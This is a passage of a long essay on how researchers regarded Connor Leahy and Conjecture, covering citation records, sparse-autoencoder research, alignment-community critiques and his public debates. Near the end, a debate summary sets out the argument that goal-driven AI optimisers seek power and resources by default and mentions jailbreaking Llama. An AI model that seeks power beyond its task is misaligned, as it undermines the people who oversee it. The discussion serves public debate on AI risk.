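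A gap that opened in the summer of 2023 would at least fit the campaigning, whereas one that opened two years later could have many other causes. Adding GPT-J-6B to the comparison would also help, because it came from EleutherAI but doesn't carry Leahy's name. If researchers were avoiding Leahy, citations of GPT-NeoX-20B should fall relative to those of GPT-J-6B, and if they were avoiding all of EleutherAI, citations of both should fall relative to those of OPT. But GPT-J-6B was released as software with an announcement and no conventional paper, so researchers cite it in several ways and a reliable count would take some work.

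### Whose names the citations carry

Even perfect yearly figures would measure credit for a group, and most readers of a citation see only the first author's name. Researchers refer to the GPT-NeoX-20B report, which lists Leahy eighth, as "Black et al." and to the Pile paper as "Gao et al." Many people who cite these papers have probably never noticed that he is an author.

Leahy shares credit for GPT-NeoX-20B with Black, Biderman and 14 other people, so withholding citations is a poor way to punish him. Scientists routinely cite people they can't stand, and a researcher who left out the reference because she disliked the pause campaign would mostly deprive his co-authors of credit. She would also be breaking an ordinary rule of scholarship, and a reviewer might ask her to put the reference back.

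Descriptions in prose are more informative because the writer has to choose whom to name. Mozilla's *Stella Biderman*, an award profile, credits Biderman with creating models including GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM, and says they "paved the way" for the boom in open-source generative AI. The profile is about her, so it had no reason to list her colleagues, and she was the lead scientist on GPT-NeoX-20B. Still, the person who stays with a project tends to become its public face. Leahy had stopped leading EleutherAI by March 2023, and some credit would have shifted to Biderman even if he had left for reasons unrelated to AI risk.

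Names sometimes go missing through clerical error. Rankless credits GPT-NeoX-20B to Biderman, Quentin Anthony, Gao and others, although Black was the first author, and its list of Gao's papers leaves out the Pile, his best-known work from that period. Nobody has a political motive for slighting Black or Gao. Leahy's absence from a list or database is therefore not evidence of anything until somebody has checked whether it also omits his co-authors.

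### Conjecture's interpretability research

Conjecture's research offers a second test, which involves fewer people and is more closely tied to Leahy's company. In late 2022 the company's staff published two pieces of work on polysemantic neurons. A neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are common, but researchers trying to understand a network would like each neuron to stand for one thing.

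The first attempt, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, proposed replacing neurons with regions. Many networks are built from units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. A simple network might have one input, *x*, and two such units, one receiving *x* and the other *x* − 1, whose outputs are added together. When *x* is below 0, both units are off and the network's output is 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first unit is on, and the output is *x*. Above 1, both are on, and the output is 2*x* − 1. The output follows a different straight line in each of these three regions, and the pattern of units that are on or off identifies the region.

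A large network works the same way, but with many inputs and an enormous number of regions. Each region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and within it the whole network reduces to a single linear formula. The Conjecture team suggested that these regions might be the natural units of meaning, and found less polysemanticity when they grouped a network's activity by region than when they looked at neurons.

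In a retrospective on its first eight months, dated 23 November 2022, Conjecture itself called the practical usefulness of polytopes "negligible", because nobody knew how to use them to interpret a network better. It also thought it had spent too long polishing the paper, partly to impress funders and partly to avoid embarrassment, and promised to publish faster and with less polish.

Three weeks later, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture posted *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which they labelled an interim research report. It started from superposition, a different explanation of polysemantic neurons. A network may need to represent more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is in French") than it has neurons. It can do so by giving each feature its own direction, a particular combination of neurons, and letting the directions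 overlap, which works as long as few features are active at the same time.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo the overlap. It takes the activity of one layer, **x**, converts it into a longer list of feature strengths, **c**, and uses the list to build a reconstruction, **x̂**. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + α Σ|cᵢ|

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second measures the sum of the feature strengths. Minimizing the second term pushes most of the strengths to zero. The number α sets the balance between the two terms.

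Suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has learned three features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). It can accurately reconstruct the activity (1, 1) either with the first two features, each at strength 1, or with the third alone at a strength of about 1.41. The penalty is lower for the single feature because the total strength is about 1.41 instead of 2. If the network combines few features at a time, the simpler explanation is more likely to be true.

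Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tested the method on artificial data built from features they had chosen, so they knew what the autoencoder should find. With suitable settings, it recovered those features. Their results on a small language model were much more tentative because nobody knew the correct features.

Other researchers took up the idea within a year. In September 2023 Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and colleagues, including Sharkey, published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They applied the method to EleutherAI's Pythia models and found the resulting features easier to interpret than those from several other methods. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* followed in October. It broke down a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of which represented something recognisable, such as DNA sequences or legal language. The paper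 cites the Conjecture post by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge.

Seven months after Leahy signed the pause letter, researchers at Anthropic, one of the companies whose work it would have interrupted, cited a blog post from his company, Conjecture. They were under little pressure to cite it, because people overlook blog posts more readily than papers. Leahy's campaigning had evidently not made Conjecture's research too controversial to cite.

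The Anthropic paper is poor evidence about Leahy himself, though. Anthropic's researchers named the people who wrote the sparse-autoencoder post, and he was not one of them. He was the last author on the polytope paper, which Conjecture judged to have no practical use. Other laboratories therefore took up the work he was less closely connected to. He deserves some credit for hiring and paying the team, which citations don't show.

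Conjecture can claim credit for an early and clear demonstration of the underlying method, but not for inventing it. Neuroscientists had used sparse coding, a close relative of the method, since the 1990s. Anthropic's researchers had discussed sparse coding as a possible answer to superposition in September 2022, before the Conjecture post appeared, and they might well have reached the same result without the post.

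The people who did the work kept the credit for it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 survey of the field, lists Sharkey first among its 29 authors, according to Stella Biderman's page in dblp, a computer-science bibliography. His co-authors include Biderman and researchers from Anthropic. Having worked for Leahy did not prevent Sharkey from leading the survey, but he had not joined Leahy's campaign, so anyone who disliked the campaign had less reason to hold it against him.

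Leahy has most likely kept the credit he earned for his work before 2023. Citations to GPT-NeoX-20B grew about as fast as those to OPT, Anthropic used the Pile after he began campaigning, and EleutherAI still names him as a founder. A boycott of the work would have shown up in these records. However, most of the credit always belonged to a group, and the records would not show whether many researchers had privately come to think less of him.

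## What alignment researchers wrote about Conjecture and its founder

The fullest written judgements of Leahy come from the small field of alignment research, and machine-learning researchers at large may see him differently. Many people in alignment already thought that advanced AI might kill everyone, so they had less reason than other researchers to object to Leahy saying so in public. But they had their own reason to watch him closely, because a careless campaigner could discredit their shared cause.

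### Conjecture's verdict on itself

On 23 November 2022, four months before the pause letter, Leahy, Black, Alfour and Scammell published *Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work*. They concluded that most of the company's efforts had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem".

Conjecture had other disappointments besides the polytope paper. Its most visible work on the theory of language models was an essay on "simulators" by two people who shared the pseudonym janus. It described a language model as something that can simulate many characters and processes, depending on the text it is given. The essay was popular, but the founders reported that experienced alignment researchers had not found it helpful. Refine, Shimi's incubator, took five people through a programme meant to generate radically different research agendas, but it fell short of that goal. Conjecture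 had also published its infohazard policy, a set of rules for keeping dangerous findings secret even from most of its own staff, partly to encourage other organisations to do the same, but none had publicly done so.

These admissions are less damning than they sound, because the founders were asking whether their work had lowered the chance of catastrophe, and hardly any alignment laboratory could have shown that after eight months. Their record might have looked respectable by the ordinary standards for a new research group, which Leahy and his colleagues said they were not using.

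The founders also described a change of direction. In March 2022 they had doubted that anyone could get AI developers and safety researchers to coordinate, but by November they were working on it directly, and they hoped to win over machine-learning researchers who had never heard a strong technical argument for alignment. This first documented step from research towards persuasion appears in the same text that reported disappointing research. Disappointment may have pushed the founders that way, though they credited other laboratories' unexpected willingness to cooperate and the consistent good faith of alignment researchers.

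Three people replied under their own names. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, praised the candour of the piece and broadly agreed with it, but did not think Conjecture had yet done anything that addressed the hard core of alignment. He was most enthusiastic about its promise to publish rough results quickly, because he thought interpretability was full of small findings that would take a day to produce and that nobody wrote up. Alex Flint, an alignment researcher, was more doubtful about speed. He said that people who made real progress on alignment seemed to have spent a long time thinking about the problem, and asked how Conjecture chose what to do in its two-week research sprints.

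Ben Pace, one of the people who run LessWrong, wrote that Conjecture's first months were about his 88th-percentile outcome, since he had thought it 87 per cent likely that the team would be less competent at alignment than it proved to be. His opinion of Conjecture therefore rose during 2022, but from a low starting point. Pace is only one person, he does not build models, and he was recalling his expectations after the fact. His account is still close to a baseline, because few people put numbers on what they had expected of Leahy's company before the campaigning.

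Pace also feared that selling products would add to the excitement about AI and distract Conjecture from alignment for years. From the little he had seen of its attempts at coordination, he thought they were "a bit misguided and harmful", because the company seemed to want everyone to be friends. He thought it should have been willing to tell people that they might be ending civilisation.

Nanda said he could not comment on Conjecture's own efforts but disagreed with the principle. He thought that working with people whose actions one considers dangerous is valuable, and that complete frankness can make it impossible. The forum lets readers vote on whether they agree with a comment separately from whether they think it is worth reading. Nanda's reply scored +37 for agreement and Pace's comment scored -4, although readers may have been disagreeing with one of the several other points Pace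 made.

Leahy's public criticism of AI companies in 2023 was much closer to what Pace had asked for. So at least one influential person in this community had criticized Conjecture for not being confrontational enough, just before others began to call it too confrontational.

### The anonymous critique

In June 2023, three months after the pause letter, two people using the pseudonym Omega published *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs: Conjecture*. One described themselves as a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience, and the other as a non-technical member of the effective altruism community. They said naming themselves would be professionally unwise, and warned readers not to assume they were unbiased or had nothing to gain.

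So only one of the two was a technical peer of Leahy's, and nobody can check that person's record or interests. Readers can still compare Omega's opinions about published research with the research itself. The claims based on private conversations are much weaker evidence, because readers don't know who is reporting them or who originally made them.

Omega thought Conjecture's research was poor. Conjecture left assumptions unclear in its posts, presented evidence that looked cherry-picked, and published isolated observations without testing them in other settings. The essay on simulators ended with bold speculation that no experiment supported. Omega judged two papers by Redwood Research, another alignment laboratory, more original and rigorous than anything in Conjecture's first research programme.

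Omega revised the critique within days, partly in response to Conjecture and to readers. The original advised against working at Conjecture. The revised version recommended most other AI safety organisations above it but said it might suit a few people. The revision was harsher about the company's research. Omega had first written that Conjecture's output, taken together, would "at best" reach the standard of a workshop paper, a less demanding kind that conferences accept for side meetings. The revision put it below that standard. Omega did not explain how two people had reached either judgement, and no reviewer had assessed the work.

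Conjecture had published no peer-reviewed articles by then. It released its findings mainly on the Alignment Forum, and Omega thought academics and industry researchers could have improved them. That criticism is fair for a laboratory that wanted to influence machine learning. But the two-week sprints were never meant to produce peer-reviewed work, and Nanda had welcomed the kind of rough, early publication that Omega considered too careless.

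The most personal of the research criticisms concerned the leadership's experience. Omega compared Conjecture's leaders with Paul Christiano, who had helped develop methods for training AI from human preferences before he founded the Alignment Research Center. Omega knew of no equally significant advance by any of Conjecture's key staff. Very few people could meet that standard, and it was more telling that Omega credited Leahy with two years of professional machine-learning experience and an undergraduate degree in computer science. The people behind Conjecture's better-received work had also been leaving. The two who wrote as janus left in late 2022, and Sharkey and several other interpretability researchers left after the company changed its agenda.

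The new agenda was cognitive emulation, an attempt to build AI systems of limited scope that reason in human-like steps, so that people could follow their reasoning. Omega found the idea extremely ambitious but could not evaluate it because Conjecture was withholding details under its infohazard policy. Several readers had asked for a concrete research path and received no answer. Secrecy may be right for dangerous research, but it leaves outsiders little reason to credit a laboratory with work they cannot see.

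### What Omega said about Leahy himself

Omega questioned Leahy's character as well as his research. Some of the criticism concerned older episodes, such as the errors in his copy of GPT-2 and his changes of position on releasing models. Omega granted that even a partial copy was impressive for an undergraduate and showed technical ability, and that Leahy had corrected himself in public, but saw no sign that he had become much more careful since.

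Omega also blamed Leahy for speeding up the race to build advanced AI. Omega wrote that EleutherAI had been pivotal in the creation of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and that Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, had recruited much of his first team from EleutherAI's Discord server. Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, reportedly warned Leahy privately that an open collective would be hard to control. Leahy's responsibility for Stability AI's part in this is remote, since he neither founded nor ran the company. Omega acknowledged that EleutherAI's models had been useful for safety research. One group had used GPT-J to study how language models store facts, and Jacob Steinhardt's academic laboratory used it widely.

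Leahy's work on AI models partly hurt his reputation among alignment researchers, and he would have met some of their disapproval even if he had never spoken to a journalist.

The most serious allegation was that Leahy told people whatever they would find most persuasive. Omega reported "credible complaints" about Conjecture's dealings with funders. An unnamed safety researcher recalled Leahy saying that he would tell investors the company was very interested in making products, when its main focus was safety. The recollection is hard to judge because it has no date. Such a pitch could have misled an investor in early 2022, but it would have been roughly true by June 2023, when Omega estimated that about a third of the staff were working on products.

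Omega had also heard that Conjecture presented its people to government as prominent AI safety experts, "when in reality they are not", and that its outreach was losing the goodwill of policymakers. These sources wanted confidentiality too. Omega conceded that this made it hard for Conjecture to respond, and later advised readers to ask around and form their own view.

This allegation conflates expertise with stature. Someone can know enough about language models to give a minister sound advice without having published notable research. Leahy had helped to build such models and had run an alignment company, and he could truthfully have told officials both things. If he told them that alignment researchers held him in high regard, that could have been false even if his advice was good. Nobody can tell which claims he made without knowing what he said in those meetings.

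Omega was nevertheless fairly warm about his public role. The pair disliked how some articles about him were framed, but they called him a vocal advocate for safety and were glad that more people were hearing about the risks. They doubted his expertise because of his research record, not his advocacy.

### Conjecture's reply

Conjecture's leaders saw a draft before publication, and Omega printed their response in full. They called the document a hit piece, "whether intentional or not", and declined to answer it line by line. They said it criticised strategies they had abandoned, presented mistakes Leahy had publicly admitted as signs of low integrity, and referred to private conversations too vaguely for them to rebut. They agreed that their research output had been weak and said they had already acknowledged this.

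They also accused Omega of relying on leaked material. In August 2022 Conjecture had discussed its plans with the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by Bankman-Fried, and with about 15 people authorised to recommend grants for it. Conjecture said most of the critique came from those confidential discussions. Omega denied this, saying more than 90 per cent of the critique was based on public information and independent impressions, but removed a description of one conversation and some figures on planned growth. Omega said the claims about misrepresentation had come from other sources.

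Conjecture attributed the hostility to disagreements about strategy "bleeding into reputational accusations". It had criticised people in effective altruism for funding and supporting OpenAI and Anthropic. It had also opposed the release of GPT-4, and it worried that the Alignment Research Center's tests had made that model look safer than it was. It noted that Omega advised job-seekers to join the alignment teams of companies whose leaders had not signed the pause letter. Conjecture wrote that anyone who really wanted to slow the race should push for a ban on developing superintelligence. Leahy's company was already recommending this ban in June, though the campaign that autumn asked governments for a pause.

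Omega answered that many people in the same community held these opinions, that Omega shared some of them, and that the opinions had played no part in its critique. This answer is persuasive about the opinions themselves. Omega called OpenAI "extremely harmful for the world" in the same document and was planning a critique of Anthropic, so Conjecture's dislike of those companies can hardly have prompted the critique of Conjecture.

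Omega's critique is less persuasive about tactics. Omega worried that Conjecture would act "unilaterally", approaching officials and journalists in ways that might damage relationships for everyone else working on the risk. Conjecture saw waiting for approval from people who supported the AI companies as part of the problem. Whether outspoken campaigning is reckless or overdue honesty depends on which strategy one favours, and Conjecture's explanation is probably right on this charge.

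Conjecture asked Omega to rewrite the piece as a set of questions, offered to publish the 2022 discussions if the other participants agreed, and repeated a standing offer to debate anyone. Omega made the tone more neutral, especially in the part about Leahy, but declined to debate for lack of time.

### The argument in the comments

A commenter who had never worked at Conjecture, and who had questions about cognitive emulation, objected that Omega was far too confident. The commenter thought it unfair to hold preliminary reports from Conjecture's sprints to a conference standard they were never meant to meet. The commenter also defended "hits-based" research, in which a lab tries many unlikely ideas in the hope that one success will make up for the failures. Such a lab will have little to show until it succeeds, and criticism of its early output pushes researchers towards small, safe projects.

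Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, was not convinced. He argued that a funder cannot support everyone who claims to be pursuing long shots, so a defender has to give reasons to expect that this particular team will eventually succeed. Omega agreed and added that $10 million and a team of twenty was a lot to commit to speculation alone.

Shah's argument is the stronger one, but how strong depends on how many important results one should expect. Suppose, for illustration, that each sprint independently has a 5 per cent chance of producing one. The chance of having none after ten sprints is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so a lack of important results would barely distinguish a good team from a hopeless one. The quality of the failed attempts would be more informative, and Omega had criticised that too. The work on sparse autoencoders, which other laboratories took up within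 months of this exchange, was arguably an important result that neither side could yet recognise.

They also disagreed about investors. The commenter had heard from current and former Conjecture staff that its backers understood the mission. Shah thought it reasonable to assume that venture capitalists want profits. Conjecture's founders had said they held a supermajority of the voting shares and full control of the board, and meant to keep both. That gave them some protection from investors but also left fewer people able to overrule Leahy, which was another of Omega's worries.

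The commenter eventually conceded that the advice to job-seekers was appropriate, though badly worded. Shah had pointed out that nobody demands much evidence before a person publicly recommends a laboratory, so it would be odd to demand much from someone who recommends against one.

Shah had no obvious grudge against Leahy's views or manner. In December 2022 the two recorded a discussion of why Leahy was more pessimistic about AI than Shah, which suggests that Shah considered him worth arguing with. Shah's comments in June were about research output and standards of evidence, and did not mention the campaigning.

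### How much the advocacy explains

Omega's complaints can be divided into 13 reasons to think less of Conjecture or Leahy. The classification below is a judgement call, especially in the row about officials.

| Omega's reason | Kind | Could people have held it before March 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Posts left assumptions unclear and seemed to select evidence | Research record | Yes |
| Leaders had little research experience | Research record | Yes |
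| No peer-reviewed papers and little contact with wider machine learning | Research record | Yes |
| Cognitive emulation was very hard and mostly secret | Research record | Partly |
| Leahy overstated his copy of GPT-2 | Conduct | Yes |
| EleutherAI added to the race, partly through Stability AI | Conduct | Yes |
| Leahy was inconsistent about releasing models | Conduct | Yes |
| The company grew too fast | Conduct | Yes |
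| It had no clear plan for balancing profit and safety | Conduct | Yes |
| Staff reacted badly to criticism | Conduct | No date given |
| Leahy told funders what they wanted to hear (unnamed sources) | Conduct | No date given |
| The company overstated its stature to officials (unnamed sources) | Conduct or advocacy | No date given |
| Its outreach to officials and the media was alarmist and unilateral | Advocacy | No date given |

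Advocacy accounts for one of the 13 reasons, or two if the allegation about officials counts as advocacy. At least eight of the reasons were available before Leahy signed the pause letter. This count gives trivial and grave complaints equal weight, however, and Omega ranked misrepresentation as the most important concern about Leahy's character.

Omega's recommendations better show which criticisms mattered most. Omega stated that Conjecture's weak research record would have been enough to advise against giving it more money, even without the concerns about trustworthiness and character. Omega based its advice to job-seekers on research quality, mentorship and character. Only the advice to take care with officials and other important contacts depended on Conjecture's outreach.

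Funders had reached a similar conclusion earlier. Conjecture spent much of 2022 seeking money from the main backers of alignment research and, according to Omega, mostly failed or got far less than it asked for. The founders described these efforts as slow and costly in their retrospective. The advocacy campaign had not yet begun, so it cannot have been what put those funders off.

Omega's treatment of other organisations also suggests that it did not consider speaking publicly about the risk of extinction from AI disqualifying in itself. The Conjecture piece was the second in a series on safety organisations with more than $10 million a year in funding. In the first, about Redwood, Omega also complained of too little engagement with mainstream machine learning. The places Omega preferred to Conjecture included the Center for AI Safety, which had just organised a public statement on extinction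 risk.

The advocacy probably hurt Leahy by making existing doubts about him matter more, though it gave Omega few new ones. Omega's first reason why a chief executive's character mattered especially at Conjecture was that the company was building relationships with governments. A researcher's old lapse in rigour is a minor matter when readers can check his results, but it matters more when he speaks for a whole field to ministers who can't.

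This judgement was more about trust than standing, and the loss may have been smaller than it looks. Alignment researchers had never agreed that Conjecture was a strong laboratory, as Pace's low expectations and funders' reluctance suggest. But Conjecture was part of their community in 2022. Its staff shared offices in Berkeley with other alignment researchers, a couple of hundred people came to a party it gave, and it was the legal and financial host of two training programmes in London. Omega wanted the community to reconsider these implicit endorsements, but also told researchers to keep reading any of Conjecture's work they found worthwhile and said the aim was not to shun the company.

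We can explain why alignment researchers were unimpressed by Conjecture without assuming a hidden dislike of activism. Conjecture's own leaders accepted the criticism of their research, and Nanda had made much the same criticism, in a friendlier tone, before the campaign started. A researcher embarrassed by Leahy's television appearances might still find it more respectable to criticise his experiments, and an anonymous author is especially hard to question about motives.

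### Conjecture's later accounts of itself

In a post on its first two years, Conjecture again admitted that most of what it had tried had not worked. It listed novel research and "state of the art language models" among its achievements, alongside advice to world leaders, television appearances and a conference in Japan. The language models would have caught Omega's attention, because Omega had predicted that commercial pressure might push the company into scaling up its own models. The founders had promised in 2022 not to go beyond the state of the art for the sake of products. Matching the state of the art does not break that promise, but it comes close to doing so.

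By then the company also described a narrower technical goal, building systems that do exactly what they are told and whose abilities their makers understand. It called this problem control, a small part of alignment. Leahy was therefore still presenting himself as the head of a technical project well after he began to campaign, and colleagues could still judge him in that role.

That changed in March 2026, when Conjecture's founder announced the closure of its research programme and his new job as a campaigner in *Conjecture: A Retrospective*. Alignment researchers who have thought less of him since then could be reacting to the programme ending without a major success or to his new job. Because he announced both together, the timing of a change in their opinion does not show which.

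## Public disputes, labels and joint letters

Machine-learning researchers outside the alignment field have mostly dealt with the campaigners in public, through posts, debates and open letters. They have usually spoken of people who warn about AI as a group, and Leahy was at most one of the people they meant. The best-known remark of this kind came from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

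### LeCun's claim about who builds AI

In the spring of 2023, LeCun called it a "simple fact" that people terrified of artificial general intelligence "are rarely the people who actually build AI models". Jai, a pseudonymous writer on the EA Forum, quoted this remark and LeCun's phrase "professional scaremongers" in a rebuttal.

LeCun presented this as an observation, but it amounts to an argument. If the people who build models know best what the models can do, and those people are seldom frightened, then the fear must come mostly from people who don't understand the technology, and everybody else can discount it. By this reasoning, most campaigners deserve little trust, though one who had built models would deserve more.

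The argument needs to know what share of builders are terrified. LeCun's sentence is about something else, the share of terrified people who are builders. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(builder | terrified) = P(terrified | builder) × P(builder) ÷ P(terrified)

Very few people build AI models, so builders will be a tiny share of the people who are terrified, almost whatever builders think. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 per cent of 100,000 builders are terrified, and 2 per cent of a billion other adults. There would then be 20,000 terrified builders and 20 million other terrified people. Only about one terrified person in a thousand would build models, which fits LeCun's claim, but a builder would be ten times as likely as another adult to be terrified.

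LeCun was presumably thinking of a smaller group, the people who warn about AI in books and newspapers. Two of the most prominent in 2023, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, were not known for training large models. If he meant this group, his remark fairly described some of its leading members, but it did not rebut their arguments.

The rebuttal by jai relied on counterexamples. Bengio had endorsed a pause, and Hinton had left Google to speak openly about the dangers. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had compared some people in AI to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. OpenAI had written that it would "operate as if these risks are existential".

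LeCun wrote "rarely" rather than "never", so these examples don't refute his claim. Two professors and a few companies are also too small a sample to support jai's further claim that serious concern was the dominant view among experts, and companies have a commercial reason to describe their products as immensely powerful. Concern is also milder than terror. In a post that a reader quoted beneath jai's original article, LeCun wrote that no one was "unconcerned" but that almost everyone thought making superhuman AI safe was "eminently doable". He compared the remaining risk to that of driving or flying. The dispute was therefore partly about how hard the safety problem is, and having trained a model does not settle that.

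Going by the public record, LeCun's generalisation fits three of the four campaigners who came from Conjecture. Leahy is the exception, but a weaker one than his reputation suggests, because other people designed and trained EleutherAI's two larger models.

The present tense in "actually build" also matters. When Leahy went from training models to campaigning, he left the group LeCun would trust for the group he wouldn't, as does any builder who becomes frightened enough to campaign full-time. If listeners trust only current builders, they exclude many of the most worried people who have built models, and so underestimate how worried builders are as a whole. Some current builders may also be keeping quiet. Hinton waited until he had left Google to speak freely, so a builder's silence is poor evidence of being unworried.

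### Opponents as colleagues and opponents as radicals

LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that many AI "doomers" hold their views because they don't think people are fundamentally good (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). In early 2024, TIME reported that he considered the claim that AI poses an existential risk "preposterous".

LeCun made his harshest comments after messages circulated from an online group of pause supporters, some of whom described panic, months of grief and trouble sleeping. In The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*, he likened the prophets of doom to apocalyptic cults. He blamed a small number of "radicals" with rich, frightened donors and great influence over policymakers, and said it had become necessary to oppose them. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, also used the word "cults", and applied it equally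 to people who expect AI to bring such abundance that they needn't save for retirement.

LeCun was describing the campaigners here as a political faction to defeat, which is close to reclassification. But he did not name Leahy, and nothing in his comments suggests that he had once regarded the campaigners as fellow researchers, so the comments are not evidence that his opinion of them fell.

He treated Bengio differently. In June 2023 LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark before a sold-out hall in Toronto. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) billed all four as AI experts and pioneers, although Tegmark had founded the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the pause letter.

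Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, was similarly polite about the letter's supporters when he and LeCun set out their objections to it. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he called them "very smart people, including our friend Yoshua Bengio". Ng included Elon Musk in the same list, so this was partly courtesy. He rejected the pause and mocked fears of "evil sentient killer robots", but he didn't suggest that Bengio had stopped being a scientist.

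Decades of research protected Bengio's credibility. Leahy had a few years at EleutherAI and a company whose research had disappointed even its founders, so the same opinions could have hurt his credibility more. But LeCun and Ng were not discussing Leahy, and how they treated Bengio can't show how they would have treated Leahy.

### What Leahy's opponents made of him

Leahy's recorded debates are more direct evidence about him. Three of the best known took place on *Machine Learning Street Talk*, a technical podcast whose host, Tim Scarfe, mostly let the speakers argue.

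The first opponent, in June 2023, was Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy on AI risk* (2023), Bach argued that regulation could not stop progress in AI and that there is no single set of human values to build into it. Leahy replied that people could find values most of them endorse, and that they had more control over the future than the default outcome suggested. The podcast's summary describes a dispute about philosophy and politics and mentions no challenge to Leahy's competence.

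Bach returned to the argument in *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, a three-hour conversation for The Inside View. In two parts of it, he responded to Leahy's warning "you die Joscha" and to Leahy's views on morality. Bach said he did not know why he should be afraid of artificial general intelligence. He thought human civilisation was fragile and would probably not last anyway, and that AI might help people to plan further ahead. He thoroughly rejected Leahy's conclusion because he had a different view of humanity's prospects, and his objection would apply equally if a more accomplished engineer had made Leahy's argument.

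Later that summer, Leahy debated George Hotz, a programmer famous for breaking the security of the iPhone and the PlayStation 3. Hotz had since founded companies that make driver-assistance systems and AI hardware. He wanted open-source AI for everyone because he feared that a government or a few firms would have superintelligence and he would not.

In this debate, Hotz proposed that no organisation should control more than a fixed share of the world's computing power, perhaps 20 per cent. Leahy answered that equal hardware would not mean equal power, because some developers had much better software. He said he knew this from having trained very large models and learned many of the secret tricks involved. Hotz did not dispute the claim, and the discussion moved on to whether the law should force developers to publish such tricks.

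A hostile opponent could have challenged Leahy's technical record. The contribution statement for GPT-NeoX-20B does not list him among those who trained the model, and outsiders knew little about the models his company had trained since. Hotz accepted Leahy as having more technical authority than the published record supports, four months after Leahy signed the pause letter.

They also argued about technical matters as equals. Leahy asked whether Hotz, given money and time, could make a version of Meta's Llama model that nobody could jailbreak, or trick into breaking its rules. Hotz said he couldn't, but called this the wrong test. He defined an aligned AI as one that takes its owner's side, and said a loyal AI might still be open to exploitation, as a loyal friend might. Leahy agreed that it was important to distinguish disloyalty from vulnerability to exploitation, and said it could be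 hard to tell which kind of failure had occurred.

Hotz at first denied that powerful optimisers (systems that search hard for ways to reach a goal) seek power by default, and attributed the human appetite for power to evolution. Leahy offered the example of a chess program whose only goal is to win. It will usually trade a pawn for a queen, because a queen gives it more ways to win. Energy and resources would likewise be useful to a system with almost any goal. Hotz said he shouldn't have challenged the point and now thought power-seeking inevitable in an optimiser. He still expected many competing AIs to keep one another in check.

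Hotz's concession shows that Leahy's campaigning had not stopped a technically skilled opponent from listening to him. It is not quite trust in the sense used here, because Hotz could check the chess argument himself instead of taking Leahy's word for it.

The debate with Guillaume Verdon, published in February 2024, is the hardest of the three to classify. Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum machine learning at Google, founded effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology, and above all AI, to advance as fast as possible. He promoted it online as Beff Jezos. Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024) divides almost three hours of debate into 20 chapters, on subjects that include leaded petrol, dangerous aliens and open-source designs for fighter jets. None is about Leahy's qualifications. The chapter headed "AI discussion" lasts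 about five minutes, so the two men had little opportunity to test each other's knowledge of machine learning, although a list of chapters would not show a passing jab.

*On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, a long commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a civil and fruitful conversation between people whose models of the world were surprisingly similar. Mowshowitz, who is himself worried about AI and so not a neutral judge, reported that Verdon's tone changed after the debate. Verdon accused Leahy of grandstanding, and then of calling for violence.

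The second accusation came from Leahy's statement that societies set limits on competition and that the state enforces them, ultimately with force. Mowshowitz thought the statement was a tactical mistake because it invited misreading, but he found no threat or call for violence in it. Both accusations concern Leahy's conduct as a debater and his politics, not his technical work.

Some people on Leahy's own side disliked his manner more than his opponents did. One reader of Mowshowitz's commentary wrote that Leahy's "culture war-esque public persona" reflected badly on AI safety, and doubted that it would do more good than harm. Another feared that his feud with the accelerationists would damage the whole community's sanity. Readers with these concerns could prefer a different advocate even if they agreed with everything Leahy said about superintelligence.

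These three opponents are a poor sample of machine-learning researchers. Bach is best known for theories of the mind, Hotz for hacking and engineering, and Verdon for physics. All three had also agreed to debate Leahy. A researcher who considered him an ignorant activist would probably have declined, so the people who debate him tend to be those who think his views are worth discussing.

### What the press called him

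Sifted, CNN, The Guardian, TIME and Fortune all used short labels to identify Leahy in headlines between 2023 and 2024. After he joined ControlAI, Modern CTO's podcast episode *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy* gave his new job in its title and an older description in its biography. Ashby (2026), a personal newsletter post titled *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming*, used the more dramatic term "whistleblower".

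| Date | Outlet | Label |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Sifted | "the man trying to stop an AI apocalypse" |
| May 2023 | CNN | "Artificial Intelligence expert" |
| October 2023 | The Guardian | "tech boss" |
| January 2024 | TIME | "Researcher" |
| February 2024 | Machine Learning Street Talk | "second-most famous AI doomer" |
| April 2024 | Fortune | "AI researcher" |
| 2026 | Modern CTO | "US Director at ControlAI"; "artificial intelligence researcher and entrepreneur" |
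| August 2026 | Ashby | "AI Whistleblower" |

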